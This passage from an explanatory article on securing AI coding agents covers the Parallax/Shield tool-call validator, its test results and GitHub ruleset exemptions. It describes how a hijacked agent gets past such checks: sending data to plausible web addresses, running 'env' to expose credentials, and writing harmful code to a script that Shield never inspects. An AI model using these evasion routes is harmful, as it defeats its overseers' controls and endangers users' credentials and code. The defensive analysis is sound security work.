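| Small language model as judge | 100% | 98.3% |
| Fixed checks on actual file paths, network addresses and permissions | 93.9% | 0% |

The fixed checks were also about 4,500 times faster than the judge. But the researchers designed both the checks and the test cases, and their judge was a very small model. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, so the judge's poor result doesn't apply to models in general.

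Checking each call separately can miss an attack made up of innocent-looking steps. In a second test, the researchers ran 12 five-step attacks, and a policy that judged each action alone missed four. The researchers' own system caught all 12 because it tracked which sensitive data an agent had read and which files the agent had written afterward.

### How Parallax separates reasoning from execution

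Putting the validator in its own process follows the principles of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975, and privilege separation, which divides a program into parts with different rights. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, applies both by using two processes. An unprivileged process handles data from the network, where attacks are most likely, and a small privileged process controls logins. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process still has to get requests past the privileged one.

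*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies the same split to agents. One process runs the model loop and keeps the conversation. It can't open files, run commands or use the network, except to contact the model provider and a second process called the engine. The engine runs the tools and contains the validator, Shield. At startup, the first process attempts several forbidden actions as a test, and the system does not run if any of them succeeds.

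Shield checks each tool call in up to five steps:

1. Rules in the engine's compiled code protect Shield's own files.
2. A written policy allows the call, denies it or sends it on, based on the type of action and the file involved. Reading a file in the workspace passes, while reading the user's SSH keys fails.
3. A set of 37 pattern rules and a small trained classifier examine shell commands and other uncertain calls. Either can block the call. If the classifier suspects an attack but isn't confident, it sends the call on.
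4. A separate language model judges the action without seeing the conversation that led to it. By default, it handles at most 100 calls a day.
5. A person decides any case that remains. If nobody answers within 300 seconds, Shield denies the call.

An error at any step also blocks the call. The engine labels sensitive data and tries to stop it from reaching the network, even if the agent copies it between files first. It saves a copy of any file before changing or deleting it, though Fokou acknowledges that a copy can't undo a sent email or a request to an outside service.

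Fokou's open-source version, OpenParallax, is a personal agent for the user's computer. Once Shield approves a command, the engine can run it with full access to that computer. A company building a background agent would do better to combine the validator with an isolated execution machine, so that a mistaken approval does less damage.

#### What the experiment measured

Fokou first tried the harmful requests on three real models. The models refused every request, with or without Shield, so the test couldn't show whether Shield was useful. Fokou then removed the model and sent prepared tool calls directly to the engine, as a completely hijacked model might.

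| | Default settings | Maximum security |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 280 of 280 (100%) |
| Legitimate actions blocked | 0 of 50 | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The default settings skip the classifier for seven types of action, including writing files and making web requests. The classifier, trained on examples of prompt injection, often misclassified ordinary file contents as attacks. Running it on every type of action would make Shield too disruptive for most coding work.

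Three attacks succeeded under the default settings. One deleted a temporary file, and another sent data to a plausible-looking web address. The third ran `env`, which prints the machine's environment variables, because the judging model classified the command as read-only. Running it would give the model any credentials stored in those variables.

The 98.9% is probably too optimistic for new attacks. Early tests exposed gaps in the policy, and Fokou added rules, including 17 of the patterns, before recording the final results. The final tests appear to have used the same cases. If so, the score partly reflects how well Fokou fixed known failures. Hegelich and colleagues report that their system blocked 93.9% of attacks before they made such fixes and 100% afterward.

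The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because zero out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Even a 2% rate would interrupt a task with 200 tool calls about four times.

Shield also depends on its judging model more than Fokou's description implies. The judging model stopped 73 of the 280 attacks. Both configurations in the experiment left it on, so the experiment didn't test Fokou's claim that the system stays safe with only the written policy, the patterns and the classifier.

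Shield's most important omission for coding agents is the content of scripts. Fokou acknowledges that Shield examines a command such as `python script.py` but doesn't analyze the script. A hijacked agent could therefore write harmful code to a file and then run it. Coding agents write and run code all day, so blocking every such command would stop them from working. If a malicious library acts during a test run that Shield has already approved, Shield has no new tool call to examine, and only the limits on the execution machine apply.

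Speed is a smaller problem. The pattern and classifier step took a median of about 1.9 seconds, so running it on 200 commands would add more than six minutes. Fokou expects a better implementation to cut the step's time to under 50 milliseconds.

Parallax doesn't solve the problem of Ana and Ben. Shield checks whether an action looks dangerous, and reading a source file usually doesn't. To refuse Ana's request, a validator would need to check who made it and what she can access.

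### Rules enforced by GitHub

The receiving service can enforce a rule on every request it gets, without relying on any software the company has built around the agent. If GitHub requires a pull request and a second person's approval for changes to the billing repository's main branch, it will reject a direct push from the harness, a credential proxy or a thief with a stolen token.

GitHub says its rulesets, which are collections of such rules, apply to Copilot just as they do to human developers. Copilot also has limits of its own. It can push only to a single branch and can't run Git commands such as `git push` directly.

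A rule doesn't help if the agent's account can bypass it, as Anthropic warns users of Claude Code's cloud sessions. Companies sometimes exempt an agent from a rule so that it can work. Copilot, for example, originally couldn't sign its commits with cryptographic proof of who made them, so GitHub disabled it in repositories that required signing. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) then let administrators exempt the agent from chosen rulesets. Five months later, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the agent could sign. A company that had exempted it only for that reason no longer needs the exemption, but the exemption presumably remains until somebody removes it. If the same ruleset also requires approval, the agent may be exempt from that as well.

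In May, GitHub (2026) also made it possible to exempt individual users and service accounts. This is more precise than exempting a whole team, but it makes exemptions easier to grant. A company that runs its agent through a service account should check whether that account is on any bypass list.

Branch rules also control only writing. They would stop the agent from changing Ben's main branch without approval, but not from reading his code on Ana's behalf. GitHub also can't check whether a permitted push is what Ana wanted. The company still needs to limit which repositories each session can read, and someone has to review the code.

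### Tracing an action to a person

If payroll code appears in a billing pull request, investigators need to find out who asked for the work, which session did it and which tool call copied the code. GitHub's record of the app's activity can't answer these questions by itself, because every employee uses the same app. The agent's own log has to supply the missing details:

| What to record | Example |
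|---|---|
| The person who asked, from a verified login | Ana |
| Everyone else whose messages reached the model | The product manager |
| The session | Session 4127 |
| The tool call, with its number, time and exact arguments | Call 38, which cloned the payroll repository at 14:02 |
| The account and credential used | The agent's GitHub app and the token's identifier, but never the token itself |
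| The decision to allow it | The rule that applied, or the person who approved the call |
| The result | The clone succeeded, with the identifier of the version it copied |

For a scheduled task, the log should name the person who created it and the event that started it.

The agent's log and GitHub's records also need a shared identifier so that investigators can match a commit to the session that produced it. Copilot puts a link to the session's log in every commit message. It lists itself as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author. Its signature confirms that Copilot made the commit and that nobody altered it afterward, but not that Ana wanted the change, since an injected instruction could have led Copilot to make it.

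To look for such an instruction, investigators need to see what the model read before the call. Otherwise they may wrongly blame Ana. They also need the network proxy's records, because the agent's log doesn't show what programs did during a shell command.

The log must also be hard to alter. OpenParallax uses a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But an attacker who controls the program that writes the log could recalculate all the later fingerprints. The company can detect this if it regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a system that the program can't change.

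Hegelich and colleagues warn that a detailed log can also help attackers by revealing file paths, security rules and where credentials are. The company should therefore keep the full log off the execution machine and give the agent only the parts it needs to continue its work.
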